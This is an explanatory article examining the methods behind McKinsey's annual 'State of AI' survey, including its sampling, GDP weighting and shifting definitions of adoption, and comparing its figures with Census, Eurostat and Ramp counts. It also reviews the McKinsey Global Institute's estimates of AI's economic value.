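# McKinsey's annual "State of AI" survey and the McKinsey Global Institute's forecasts of AI's economic value

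## How McKinsey's survey is run

Since 2018, the global consulting firm McKinsey & Company has run an online survey about once a year in which managers and employees around the world report whether their organizations use artificial intelligence (AI), what they gain from it and which of its risks they manage. Recent editions are titled "The state of AI", and the press often cites them as a measure of how far AI has spread through business. The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the firm's business and economics research arm, separately uses models to estimate how much economic value AI could create, most of which nobody has obtained yet.

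The consulting side of the firm leads the survey. The 2026 edition has four authors, and the first two, Dan Tinkoff and Lieven Van der Veken, are global leaders of QuantumBlack, which VentureBeat's *Generative AI is quickly infiltrating organizations, McKinsey reports* (2023) describes as McKinsey's AI arm. QuantumBlack's data scientists and engineers work on clients' AI projects. *The state of AI in 2026* names no outside sponsor, so McKinsey presumably pays for the survey itself. According to the McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us*, the firm's partners also provide all of the institute's funding, and no business, government or other institution commissions its work.

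Michael Chui has worked on the survey and co-written MGI's estimates of what AI could be worth. He was an MGI partner when he worked on the first online survey, published as McKinsey's *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018), and on *The state of AI in 2020* (2020), *The state of AI in 2021* (2021) and *The state of AI in 2022* (2022). He is also an author of the 2026 edition, now as a senior fellow.

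McKinsey therefore sells advice on the technology whose benefits it measures, which is a good reason to look closely at its method. It has also published results unfavorable to AI, as in 2022, when it reported that adoption had plateaued.

### From a study of executives to an annual survey

Charts in recent editions start in 2017, a year before the online survey began. The 2017 figure (20 percent of companies using AI) comes from a June 2017 MGI report, *Artificial intelligence: The next digital frontier?* For that report, MGI surveyed top executives at 3,073 companies across 14 sectors and 10 countries in Asia, Europe and North America. MGI described these executives as "AI-aware", which suggests that the sample excluded executives who were not yet aware of AI.

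The online survey that followed ran from 6 to 16 February 2018 and drew 2,135 respondents from all regions, with a wide range of jobs and lengths of service. It counted individuals, whereas the earlier data counted companies, and it worded the question differently. McKinsey explained the difference in an endnote at the time, but by 2026 the chart's source line credited the whole series, including 2017, to the "McKinsey Global Surveys on the state of AI".

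| Edition | When people answered | Respondents | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | Executives at 3,073 companies | MGI study, 10 countries |
| 2018 | 6–16 February | 2,135 | First online survey |
| 2020 | 9–19 June | 2,395 | |
| 2021 | 18 May–29 June | 1,843 | |
| 2022 | 3–27 May and 15–17 August | 1,492 | |
| 2023 | 11–21 April | 1,684 | Generative AI questions begin |
| 2024, second survey | Later in 2024 | 1,491 | Published March 2025 |
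| 2025 | 25 June–29 July | 1,993 | Includes questions on AI agents |
| 2026 | 4 May–8 June | 1,719 | |

McKinsey also ran the survey in 2019 and early 2024. Most of the dates and counts above come from McKinsey's own notes on method. The 2023 row comes from VentureBeat, and the count for the second 2024 survey comes from *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows*, an article in the Australian trade publication IDM. *The state of AI* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) presented the results of that second survey.

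The subject matter has moved with the technology. In 2018 the questionnaire covered nine AI capabilities, among them physical robots and the automation of routine office processes; by 2022 the list had grown to 15. Questions on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, arrived in 2023. The 2025 edition asked about agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own, and McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* breaks down the answers by industry and business function. (The "virtual agents" on the 2018 list were conversational interfaces, an earlier and much simpler thing.)

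### Who answered in 2026

Between 4 May and 8 June 2026, 1,719 people in 97 countries completed the online questionnaire. Thirty-six percent said they worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The share was 38 percent in 2025, according to IDM's *McKinsey: Few Organisations Fully Scaling AI Despite Uptake*.

Early in the survey, McKinsey asks respondents whether their organizations regularly use AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or manufacturing. In 2026, 1,521 said yes, and many of the later questions went only to them. McKinsey recalculates some of the resulting percentages as shares of the full sample and leaves others as shares of the AI users, so readers have to check the footnote under each chart to see which group a percentage refers to.

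The respondents are mostly senior, although McKinsey describes them as "participants at all levels". For a question put to people who use AI in their own jobs, Tinkoff and colleagues list 654 top executives, 424 other executives and senior managers, 217 midlevel managers and 195 employees without managerial duties. The first two groups make up 72 percent of those respondents. Technology and professional services firms together account for 438 respondents, about a quarter of the full sample.

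### What the weighting does

Before calculating percentages, McKinsey weights each answer by the share of global gross domestic product (GDP) that the respondent's country contributes. The company says this adjusts for differences in response rates between countries.

Take an invented world of two countries. Country A produces 80 percent of global GDP and country B 20 percent, but only 40 of the 100 respondents live in A. In A, 32 of the 40 say their organization uses AI (80 percent). In B, 24 of the 60 do (40 percent). A plain count gives 56 out of 100, or 56 percent. Weighting restores each country to its share of GDP:

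0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 40% = 72%

Each answer from A has a weight of 80/40 = 2, and each answer from B has a weight of 20/60 = 1/3, so one answer from A counts as much as six from B.

This is the usual way to correct for uneven response. But McKinsey does not publish its formula, and its one-sentence description would also fit a cruder method that multiplies every answer by the country's GDP share without adjusting for how many people there responded. In the example, that method gives 69 percent.

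The weighting seems to have little effect on the most quoted number, the AI adoption rate. In 2020, 1,151 of 2,395 respondents (48 percent) said their organizations had adopted AI, and McKinsey published a weighted figure of 50 percent. The unweighted and weighted figures were 55 and 56 percent in 2021, and they differed by less than one point in both 2022 and 2026. If the survey is seriously inaccurate, an uneven mix of countries is probably not the main cause.

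Company size could matter much more, and GDP weighting doesn't correct for it. The owner of a ten-person firm and a manager at a multinational in the same country get the same weight. In 2026, 54 percent of respondents from organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue reported "scaling" AI (spreading it more widely after experiments and pilots), compared with one-third of those from smaller organizations. Billion-dollar companies are a tiny minority of the world's firms, so if every company counted equally, the overall figure would be close to one-third instead of the published 44 percent.

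The weights also don't correct for who chooses to respond. A manager who has just led an AI project may be more willing to answer an AI survey than one whose company has none, and this can happen within every country at once. McKinsey's notes on method don't mention any limit on how many people can answer from one firm. Five managers at the same bank would add five answers, possibly conflicting, about one organization.

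### How far off the percentages could be

Suppose for a moment that the respondents were a random sample. Chance alone would still make the result differ from the true figure, and the standard formula for the 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving a certain answer and n the number of people asked. The margin is widest when p is one half. For all 1,719 respondents it is then 2.4 percentage points either way. For the 92 "AI high performers", the respondents who credit AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and call its value significant, it is 10 points. For the 44 respondents from insurance companies it is 15, so most of the differences between industries in McKinsey's charts could be noise.

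A change from one year to the next is subject to sampling error in both surveys. Among respondents whose organizations use AI, the share who said their organizations were scaling it rose from 38 percent in 2025 to 44 percent in 2026. With 1,753 respondents in the first year and 1,521 in the second, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.4 points, so the six-point rise is larger than chance would usually produce.

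Weighting widens these margins, because a few heavily weighted answers can sway the total. Statisticians measure the lost precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the two-country example it is 100² / 166.7 = 60, so 100 weighted answers are only as informative as 60 unweighted ones. Nobody outside McKinsey can do this calculation for the real survey without the firm's weights.

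The margin of error covers only the chance variation in a random sample. Nothing in McKinsey's notes indicates that it draws its respondents at random, and a sample that is not random can be wrong by far more than that margin. For example, a survey might invite 10,000 managers, 60 percent of them at organizations that use AI. If 10 percent of the managers at those organizations respond but only 5 percent of the others do, the survey gets 600 responses from the first group and 200 from the second, and reports that 75 percent of organizations use AI. The formula gives a margin of 3 points, but the result is 15 points too high. Inviting ten times as many managers would shrink the margin to about 1 point and leave the result at 75 percent.

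Comparisons over time are safer if similar people respond each year. McKinsey checked this once. When Tinkoff and colleagues compared the job cuts that respondents had expected in 2025 with those reported in 2026, they also looked separately at the 552 people who had completed both surveys. They write that the findings for this group "fully reflected that of the overall sample", but they give no figures for the group.

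The 552 people who answered both surveys are about a third of the 2026 sample. If their answers moved in the same way as everyone else's, a change in who took part is unlikely to explain the shift. But this check cannot show that either year's figures are accurate. People who answer two AI surveys in a row are, if anything, more interested in AI than people who answer one, so any bias towards enthusiasts would affect both years.

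McKinsey does not publish enough about its method for outsiders to judge the sample. It says it weights the responses because response rates differ, but the three-sentence note on method in the 2026 edition includes no response rate and no account of where McKinsey finds the people it invites. McKinsey also does not provide the raw data with the report. The notes for 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2022 use nearly the same wording and have the same gaps. The 2021 edition also states that McKinsey updated some data and analyses in September 2022, but does not identify which.

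With the response rate, the source of the invitations and anonymized answers, other researchers could reweight the results by company size or industry and see how much the headline figures change. The response rate alone would not show whether the survey is accurate, since a survey with a low rate can still be accurate if the people who ignore it resemble those who answer.

### When respondents become companies

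Most charts in the 2026 edition are labeled "% of respondents", but the text is less careful and sometimes presents shares of respondents as shares of organizations. In the main findings, 37 percent of respondents attribute at least some of their organization's operating profit to AI. Tinkoff cites this figure as "only 37 percent of organizations" in a signed commentary a few pages later. The introduction also refers to "nearly a third of organizations" deciding against a software purchase because they could build the product themselves, but the detailed finding is about respondents.

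McKinsey was already treating survey respondents as companies in January 2023, when an article on its website called the 2022 edition "our annual survey of 1,500 companies". That edition had 1,492 participants, and the article counted each one as a company. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* (2025) does the same in a sentence that supports a claim about "most companies" with a percentage of respondents.

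Journalists also report shares of respondents as shares of companies. Estrada (2026), in *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work gets done*, covered the latest edition for *Fortune* on 2 September 2026. Her article correctly describes a survey of 1,719 professionals and business leaders, and it gives several results as shares of respondents. But it calls the high performers "the 6% of organizations" that credit AI with at least 5 percent of profit, and the accompanying summary refers to "only 37% of companies" seeing an effect on the bottom line.

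Counting respondents and counting companies can give very different results. If six managers at one bank report a gain from AI, and four people at four other firms report none, then 60 percent of respondents see a gain but only 20 percent of companies do. Nobody outside McKinsey can convert the survey's percentages of respondents into percentages of companies, because McKinsey does not publish how many separate organizations its respondents work for. The 2017 study is the only one in the series whose published sample size is a number of companies (3,073).

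## The share of organizations using AI, and how it compares with other counts

In May and June 2026, 89 percent of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent of American businesses used AI, based on a government survey that closed the day before McKinsey's opened. Comparing the two figures requires knowing what McKinsey counts as using AI, a definition it has changed three times since 2017.

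### Four definitions in ten years

Tinkoff and colleagues list the definitions in a footnote to their chart of the series. The table shows them alongside the results and the share of organizations using generative AI, which McKinsey charted from 2023 to 2025. The 2026 edition gives no overall figure for generative AI.

| Survey | Uses AI | Uses generative AI | What counted as using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
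| 2017 | 20% | | Using AI at scale or in a core part of the business |
| 2018 | 47% | | Embedding at least one AI capability in processes or products |
| 2019 | 58% | | Same as 2018 |
| 2020 | 50% | | Having adopted AI in at least one function |
| 2021 | 56% | | Same as 2020 |
| 2022 | 50% | | Same as 2020 |
| 2023 | 55% | 33% | Same as 2020 |
| 2024, first survey | 72% | | Same as 2020 |
| 2024, second survey | 78% | 71% | Same as 2020 |
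| 2025 | 88% | 79% | Regularly using AI in at least one function |
| 2026 | 89% | | Same as 2025 |

The reported share of organizations using AI more than doubled between 2017 and 2018, but McKinsey had replaced a demanding test of AI use with an easier one and switched from surveying companies to surveying individuals. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much AI use grew.

McKinsey's 2019 *Global AI Survey* allows a fairer comparison because it covered the same nine AI capabilities as the year before. The share of organizations using AI rose by 11 points. In retail, it rose 35 points, to 60 percent. It seems unlikely that a third of the world's retailers took up AI in one year, and a small, changing group of retail respondents is a likelier cause.

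Reported adoption fell from 58 to 50 percent in 2020, when McKinsey changed the question. McKinsey noted the change at the time and described the result as "no increase" in adoption. Adoption was about equal across regions in 2019, but in 2020 respondents at companies based in Latin America and other developing countries were much less likely than others to report it.

McKinsey then kept the same definition until 2024, yet the share rose six points in 2021 and fell six points in 2022. With random samples of that size, chance would usually change the share by no more than about three points. So either one in nine of the organizations using AI gave it up within a year, or the people who answered in 2022 differed from those who answered in 2021. The second seems more plausible, which is a reason to be cautious about any six-point change in the survey.

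The share of organizations using AI rose most under an unchanged definition between April 2023 and early 2024, from 55 to 72 percent. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and generative AI accounts for most of the growth that followed. The share of respondents whose organizations used AI but no generative AI fell from 22 percent in 2023 to 9 percent in 2025. Although the definition stayed the same, respondents' understanding of "AI" had changed. An organization could now qualify because its marketing staff drafted text with a chatbot, a much smaller commitment than the robots and forecasting systems of 2018.

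The rise from 78 to 88 percent in 2025 coincides with the switch to "regular use", which could have raised or lowered the figure. "Regular use" excludes a single trial, which would lower it, but can include employees' daily use of a chatbot that their organization never formally adopted, which would raise it. The one-point rise in 2026 could be due to chance. Almost nine in ten respondents already say yes, so the figure has little room to rise further.

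### How deep the use goes

Other measures in McKinsey's survey have more room to change. In 2026, 44 percent of AI users, or about 39 percent of all respondents, reported scaling AI across the enterprise. The share still experimenting fell from 32 to 22 percent in a year. Fifty-six percent of respondents reported AI in three or more business functions, up from 51 percent. In 2025, only 7 percent said their organizations had fully scaled AI. The 2026 charts merge that group into "at least scaling", so they don't show whether it has grown.

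AI agents are at an earlier stage of adoption, and the gap between large and smaller organizations has widened. Forty percent of respondents at organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. No more than 12 percent of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function. Chatbots are the most widely scaled tool, at 47 percent.

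The measured adoption rate depends heavily on how much AI use counts as adoption. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score large listed US companies from 1 to 5, based on the paragraphs about AI in the annual reports they must file with the securities regulator. For 2025, it found no sign of adoption at 18 percent of the companies, so about 82 percent were at least exploring AI. Only 21 percent scored 4 or 5, meaning that they had AI in production with expected financial results or had built it deeply into the business. McKinsey's main question uses a low threshold, close to the one that gives 82 percent.

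### Three other counts

The Census Bureau's figure comes from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks whether a business used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Yu and colleagues describe a sample of about 1.2 million businesses from the government's business register. Malik (2025), in *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America*, reports that the bureau contacts about 200,000 of them every two weeks and that around 16 percent answer the AI questions. Most businesses don't answer the Census Bureau's questions either, but the bureau draws its sample at random from a known list and adjusts its weights for those that don't reply.

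Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 19.95 percent of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024, as reported in the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The data come from harmonised surveys, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of Eurostat's latest report. Eurostat measures the use of particular technologies. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* lists text analysis, language generation and speech recognition among those in the 2024 round.

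National statistics offices have since published 2026 results, and some are far higher. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in one year. In Latvia the share rose 6.3 points, to 18.5 percent, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). The EU-wide figure for 2025 is probably well out of date.

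Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, measures AI adoption using its US customers' purchases rather than a survey. Ramp (2026) counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product, and 55.9 percent did so in September 2026.

| Source | Share using AI | Population | What counts | Time window | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 89%, May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | No fixed period | Country's share of global GDP |
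| U.S. Census Bureau | 19.8%, to 3 May 2026 | US businesses, including the smallest | Use in any business function | Past two weeks | Adjusts for sampling and nonresponse; each business counts equally |
| Eurostat, via the Cyprus Mail | 19.95%, 2025 | EU enterprises with at least 10 employees | Use of AI technologies | Annual survey | Result is a share of enterprises, whatever their size |
| Ramp | 55.9%, September 2026 | More than 85,000 US businesses on its platform | A payment for an AI product | One month | None described |

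### What could explain the gap

Geography explains almost none of the 69-point gap between McKinsey's figure and the Census Bureau's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of an annual collection of data on AI, breaks McKinsey's 2025 results down by region and shows that 90 percent of organizations in North America and 91 percent in Europe used AI. Official statisticians in both places counted about 20 percent.

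The time window can't explain much either. An organization that uses AI regularly will nearly always have used it in the past two weeks.

A change in the wording of its question nearly doubled the Census Bureau's figure for AI use. Until November 2025 the bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and 10 percent said yes in late October. Once it asked about use in any business function, the share was between 17 and 20 percent. The new question is close to McKinsey's, so wording can account for only a small part of the remaining gap between the two surveys.

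Company size accounts for more of the gap. The Census figure counts every business equally, and most businesses are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census answers by employment, which raises the rate for November 2025 to January 2026 from 18 to 32 percent. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the Census rate in spring 2026 was 37 percent. The highest rates in the paper are for very large firms in information, professional services and finance, at 50 to 60 percent, or 60 to 70 percent when weighted by employment. Even those weighted rates are some 20 to 30 points below McKinsey's figure, and only about four in ten McKinsey respondents work in comparable industries.

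McKinsey's own data also suggest that size is not the main cause. In the 2025 results that Stanford HAI reproduces, only 9 percent of respondents at organizations with less than $100 million in revenue said that they were not using AI. Reweighting the survey by company size would therefore barely move the share using AI. (The lowest revenue bracket is very wide, so the survey may still contain few firms as small as those that dominate the Census count.)

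Firm size may explain more of the gap between McKinsey's figure and official counts in Europe. In Finland, 83 percent of enterprises with at least 100 employees used AI in spring 2026, which is close to McKinsey's level. In Latvia, the rate was 62.9 percent for large enterprises and 15.3 percent for small ones. Large firms in Latvia are surprisingly far ahead of large firms in the United States, probably partly because the questionnaires differ.

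Informal use may also explain some of the difference. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of US firms (41 percent weighted by employment), including some firms that reported no use in any business function. A McKinsey respondent who sees colleagues using a chatbot may well count that as regular use by the organization.

Estimates of AI adoption also depend on who answers the survey. Allen (2026) compared three US surveys from late 2025 in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41 percent reported using generative AI for work. Senior leaders' answers in the third survey implied that 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit counted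 (firms or workers) probably matter most. He also lists how questions are framed, how substantial the use has to be, what different respondents know, and their wish to give a socially desirable answer.

The employment-weighted Census figure suggests that these other causes deserve more attention. It is 46 points lower than the figure from the survey of senior leaders, even though both count by employment and cover the same country in nearly the same months. McKinsey's respondents are also mostly executives, and its results are much closer to those of the leaders' survey than to the Census figure.

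Self-selection could in theory explain the rest of the gap. If the true rate among the organizations McKinsey reaches were 37 percent, the Census figure for large US firms, people at AI-using organizations would have to be 14 times as likely to respond as everyone else to produce McKinsey's 89 percent, which is hard to believe. If the true rate were 65 percent, they would have to be about four times as likely, which is possible for an online survey about AI. The causes overlap, so nobody can divide the gap exactly among them.

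Ramp's figure is a useful check because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their employer. It undercounts AI use by missing free tools and subscriptions that employees buy on personal accounts, and overcounts it by including subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp's customers are also unusual. Half of the small businesses on its platform pay for AI, whereas the Census Bureau finds AI use at less than 20 percent of firms with four or fewer employees. Companies that choose a newer financial platform may also be quicker to buy other software.

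Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* argued instead that the Census survey was underreporting AI use, and its *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) called adoption surveys "often unreliable". The Census figure may be too low, but Ramp can't prove that with a sample of its own customers. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) said that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%", but three months later the company's index stood at 55.9 percent.

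An adoption rate counts each business that pays for AI once, however much it spends. In Ramp's data for September 2026, the median business paying for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the median among the top 1 percent was $9,567.53.

### Who relies on the figure, and who disputes it

Stanford's AI Index has done a lot to spread McKinsey's numbers, though with warnings. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that respondents "are limited by their perception of their organization's AI adoption". The 2026 edition uses McKinsey's figures for corporate AI use by region, industry and business function, for stages of deployment, and for agents. It cautions that the results are self-reported and should be treated as "directional rather than comprehensive".

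The warning isn't applied consistently. The chapter highlights describe 88 percent of respondents as "88% of surveyed organizations". They also give generative AI use as 70 percent, while the main text and chart give 79 percent. The chart presents the whole series from 2017 as the share using AI "in at least one function", although McKinsey used other definitions before 2020.

Economists who study American firms tend to start with Census data. Allen's three surveys don't include McKinsey's. Yu and colleagues open by citing the 19.8 percent figure as evidence that enterprise adoption "remains limited", and they check their own measure against Census data.

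Malik criticizes McKinsey by name. He found that about 7 percent of US firms used AI under the older Census wording, compared with McKinsey's 78 percent for 2024, and attributed the higher figure partly to a global sample "skewed toward large enterprises". That criticism is fair, but Malik also describes the 78 percent as a share of the world's largest companies. It was a share of all respondents, only 42 percent of whom worked at firms with more than $500 million in revenue, according to his own footnote. There seems to be little detailed published criticism of the adoption figure, and Malik's is one short paragraph in a paper about something else.

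Benaich (2026) gives the best defence of McKinsey in *AI adoption in 2026*, which compares McKinsey, Ramp and the Census Bureau and argues that there is no single adoption rate. McKinsey surveys managers, Ramp counts payments and the Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses. Their data describe different populations, so a difference between their results doesn't show that any of them is wrong. Benaich, an investor at Air Street Capital, also publishes the similarly named but separate *State of AI Report* each year.

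This is true of the headline figures but less convincing for groups that ought to overlap, such as large American companies, where the Census Bureau finds 37 percent using AI and McKinsey's respondents report about 90 percent. Benaich also asks anyone who quotes an adoption rate to state its population, period and definition. The period and definition of McKinsey's 89 percent are easy to give, but the population is not.

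## How MGI estimates AI's value and where survey data enter

MGI has valued AI in two main ways. In 2018 it simulated how much more the world would produce by 2030 if companies adopted AI at a plausible pace, and arrived at about $13 trillion. In 2023 McKinsey added up what generative AI could be worth if everyone used it, which came to $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. Only the first figure drew on survey answers about AI, and those came from the 2017 study of executives, before the annual online survey existed.

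### The 2018 simulation

The September 2018 discussion paper *Modeling the impact of AI on the world economy* covers five kinds of AI: computer vision, natural language, virtual assistants, advanced machine learning and robotic process automation (software that carries out routine office steps). MGI first estimated how quickly companies would adopt these, using executives' answers to the 2017 survey and a separate McKinsey survey on digitization. To estimate the gains, it combined the results with about 400 use cases, each an application of AI to one business problem, and a database of work that machines could do.

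In the model, a company has "adopted" a kind of AI once it pilots it in one function, and has reached "full absorption" once it uses all five kinds throughout the organization. In the average simulation, about 70 percent of companies adopt at least one kind by 2030, and fewer than half reach full absorption.

Uptake follows an S-curve, slow at first because learning and installation are expensive, then faster as competitors react and companies build up skills. A standard formula for such a curve is

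share in year t = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where m is the year in which the share reaches one half and k sets the speed. With m = 2030 and an invented k of 0.5, the share is under 1 percent in 2020, 8 percent in 2025 and 27 percent in 2028. MGI's results have the same character: McKinsey wrote that AI's contribution to growth in 2030 might be at least three times that of the first five years. MGI also warned readers not to take a slow start as proof that the effect would be small. That is reasonable advice, but it means that weak results in the early 2020s could hardly have counted against the model.

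In MGI's model, competition pushes companies to adopt AI and moves sales from slow adopters to fast ones. Front-runners could double their cash flow by 2030, while companies that never adopt AI could lose about 20 percent of theirs. A sale taken from a rival adds nothing to world output, so MGI has to remove such transfers before it counts the gains from new products.

MGI then subtracts the costs of the transition, such as installing the systems, retraining staff and the spending lost when people are out of work. The result depends heavily on those people finding new jobs. MGI expected total demand for labor to stay roughly flat, because job losses of around 15 percent would offset employment gains of about 5 percent from AI investment and about 10 percent from higher productivity.

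The net result is 1.2 percentage points of extra GDP growth a year. Compounded over 12 or 13 years, that makes output 15 to 17 percent higher, in line with MGI's published 16 percent. MGI seems to have expressed the gain relative to the economy of 2017, since $13 trillion is 16 percent of about $81 trillion, roughly what the world produced that year. The estimated gain is 20 to 25 percent for the leading countries and 5 to 15 percent for developing ones.

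MGI called this a simulation, not a forecast, and described it as a guide to AI's potential. One weakness is the survey data. If the "AI-aware" executives surveyed in 2017 were quicker to adopt AI than others, the simulated uptake is too fast from the start.

### Did adoption outrun the model?

McKinsey's survey put AI adoption at 72 percent in early 2024, above the level MGI's model projected for 2030. The two percentages measure different things, so the comparison does not show that MGI was too cautious.

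MGI's summary describes its 70 percent adoption figure as a share of companies, but in the technical appendix it is a share of economic activity, so large companies count for more than small ones. McKinsey's survey does not weight companies by size. The closest official equivalent to MGI's figure is probably the U.S. Census figure weighted by employment, which was 32 percent in the winter of 2025–26. By that measure, U.S. adoption would have to more than double by 2030 to reach the 70 percent in MGI's model.

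The model and the survey also define adoption differently. The model counts a single pilot as adoption, whereas the 2024 survey asked whether the organization had adopted AI in at least one function. The survey's standard is stricter, which makes its 72 percent figure look more impressive, but generative AI had made that standard much easier to meet.

More importantly, most of the $13 trillion depends on full absorption. Very little of it would materialize if 70 percent of companies ran one pilot each. The survey's closest measure of full absorption is the share of respondents who said their organizations had fully scaled AI, which was 7 percent in 2025. Even a figure that low is compatible with MGI's result, since the invented curve above passes through 8 percent before reaching one half in 2030. But it isn't evidence for the result, because many other curves pass through the same point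 and level off early. Respondents can also report fully scaled AI at organizations that use only one or two of the five kinds.

The comparison also isn't fully independent, because McKinsey's chart of AI adoption begins with the same 2017 study that MGI used to build the model.

### The 2023 estimate for generative AI

*The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, estimates the technology's potential value at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, without using an adoption curve. McKinsey examined 63 use cases across 16 business functions and estimated how much each could save as a share of current spending. For customer service the range was 30 to 45 percent, so a company that spends $10 million a year on it would save $3 million to $4.5 million. Where a use case brings in revenue, as in marketing, McKinsey converted the gain into an equivalent saving to avoid assuming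 that any market would grow. About three-quarters of the total comes from customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development.

Generative AI can also help with work outside the 63 use cases, such as writing routine emails. To include this work, McKinsey divided about 850 occupations into some 2,100 activities, estimated how much of each the technology could do, and used wages to value the time saved. After removing the overlap with the use cases, it put generative AI's total at $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion. Adding older kinds of AI gives the largest range.

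| Yearly potential, in trillions of dollars | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Older AI and analytics | 11.0 | 17.7 |
| Generative AI, 63 use cases only | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Generative AI, with wider worker productivity | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| All AI (first and third rows) | 17.1 | 25.6 |

About two-thirds of the final figure therefore comes from older AI, not generative AI. The table also shows where the report gets its claim that the 63 use cases raise the value of all AI by "15 to 40 percent". The 15 percent is the low estimate for generative AI divided by the high estimate for older AI (2.6/17.7), and the 40 percent is the high estimate for generative AI divided by the low estimate for older AI (4.4/11.0). Dividing low by low gives about 24 percent, and dividing high by high gives about 25 percent.

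The totals assume that the whole economy uses the technology, that the economy has its 2022 size and structure, that AI can do only what it could do in 2023, and that no new categories of product appear. The first assumption makes the estimate far higher than what companies could obtain soon. The last two lower it, and AI's abilities have grown a great deal since 2023.

McKinsey assumes complete adoption when it calculates totals like the $4.4 trillion, so surveys of AI adoption can't affect them. The calculations do use official wage and employment statistics, which come largely from government surveys of employers. The estimates of what the technology can do rest mostly on expert judgment.

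The 2023 report also contains projections that depend on the pace of adoption. McKinsey modeled that pace from technical progress, costs and the time technologies take to spread, and concluded that half of today's work activities could be automated at some point between 2030 and 2060. On that basis, it projected that generative AI would add 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year to labor productivity through 2040, and that all automation together would add 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points a year. These projections are far less well known than the $4.4 trillion estimate but, unlike it, could be tested against later productivity data.

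### One sum under several names

McKinsey's website lists the 2023 report under McKinsey Digital, the firm's technology practice, while MGI's later work cites it as an MGI publication. Its authors fit both descriptions. *How generative AI could add trillions to the global economy*, a summary for the World Economic Forum, was written by Yee, Chui and colleagues, who include MGI partners and QuantumBlack's two global leaders, Alex Singla and Alex Sukharevsky. Singla and Sukharevsky were also the first two authors on the March 2025 survey.

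The report describes its totals as economic benefits. Fast Company's *AI could increase corporate profits by $4.4 trillion a year*, an article McKinsey wrote about its own research, calls the same sum "global corporate profits". Yee and colleagues present it as value added to the global economy and compare it with the United Kingdom's GDP of $3.1 trillion. A picture caption in the same article adds "by 2040", but that date applies to the productivity projection, and the sum has no date.

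These names aren't interchangeable. A saving becomes profit only if the company keeps it. McKinsey assumes that every company uses generative AI, so competition would probably force many of them to pass savings on to customers as lower prices. The 2018 simulation accounted for competition explicitly. A saving adds to GDP only if the people whose time it frees produce something else. Some benefits are neither profit nor GDP. For example, Stanford HAI estimated that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. "Potential savings at current prices and wages" would be a more accurate name for McKinsey's total.

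### From potential to a date

MGI changed its method in November 2025. In *Agents, robots, and us*, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that AI and automation could be worth $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030. For each occupation it multiplied three numbers and then added up the results:

value = number of workers × annual wage × share of hours automated by 2030

The last number averages 27 percent, the midpoint between an early and a late scenario, and ranges from 20 percent in healthcare to 31 percent in manufacturing. Dividing $2.9 trillion by 27 percent gives about $10.8 trillion, roughly the total American wage bill. So the estimate is the pay for the hours that machines would take over. MGI attributes $1.4 trillion of the estimate to recent advances in generative AI and the rest to older capabilities.

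The calculation leaves out the cost of buying and running the systems, which makes the figure too high as a measure of net gain, but it also leaves out whatever people do with the time they save, which makes it too low. According to an endnote, the analysis does not cover effects on GDP, productivity or employment. The $2.9 trillion is therefore not comparable with the $13 trillion estimate from 2018, which was meant to measure extra output after costs.

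This method does need an adoption rate, but again MGI doesn't take it from the survey. MGI models the pace of adoption from the time needed to integrate new systems, the relative cost of technology and labor, and obstacles such as labor law and customer acceptance. It cites the 2025 survey only as context, saying that nearly 90 percent of companies "have invested in the technology" and fewer than 40 percent report measurable gains. The survey asked about regular use of AI, which isn't the same as investment.

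The older approach, which ignores timing, would give $6.4 trillion for the United States and $28.7 trillion for the world. MGI says the global figure is up from about $26 trillion. This increase is a poor measure of how much AI has improved, because wages have risen since 2023 and the $26 trillion figure seems to be the top of that year's range, which started at $17.1 trillion.

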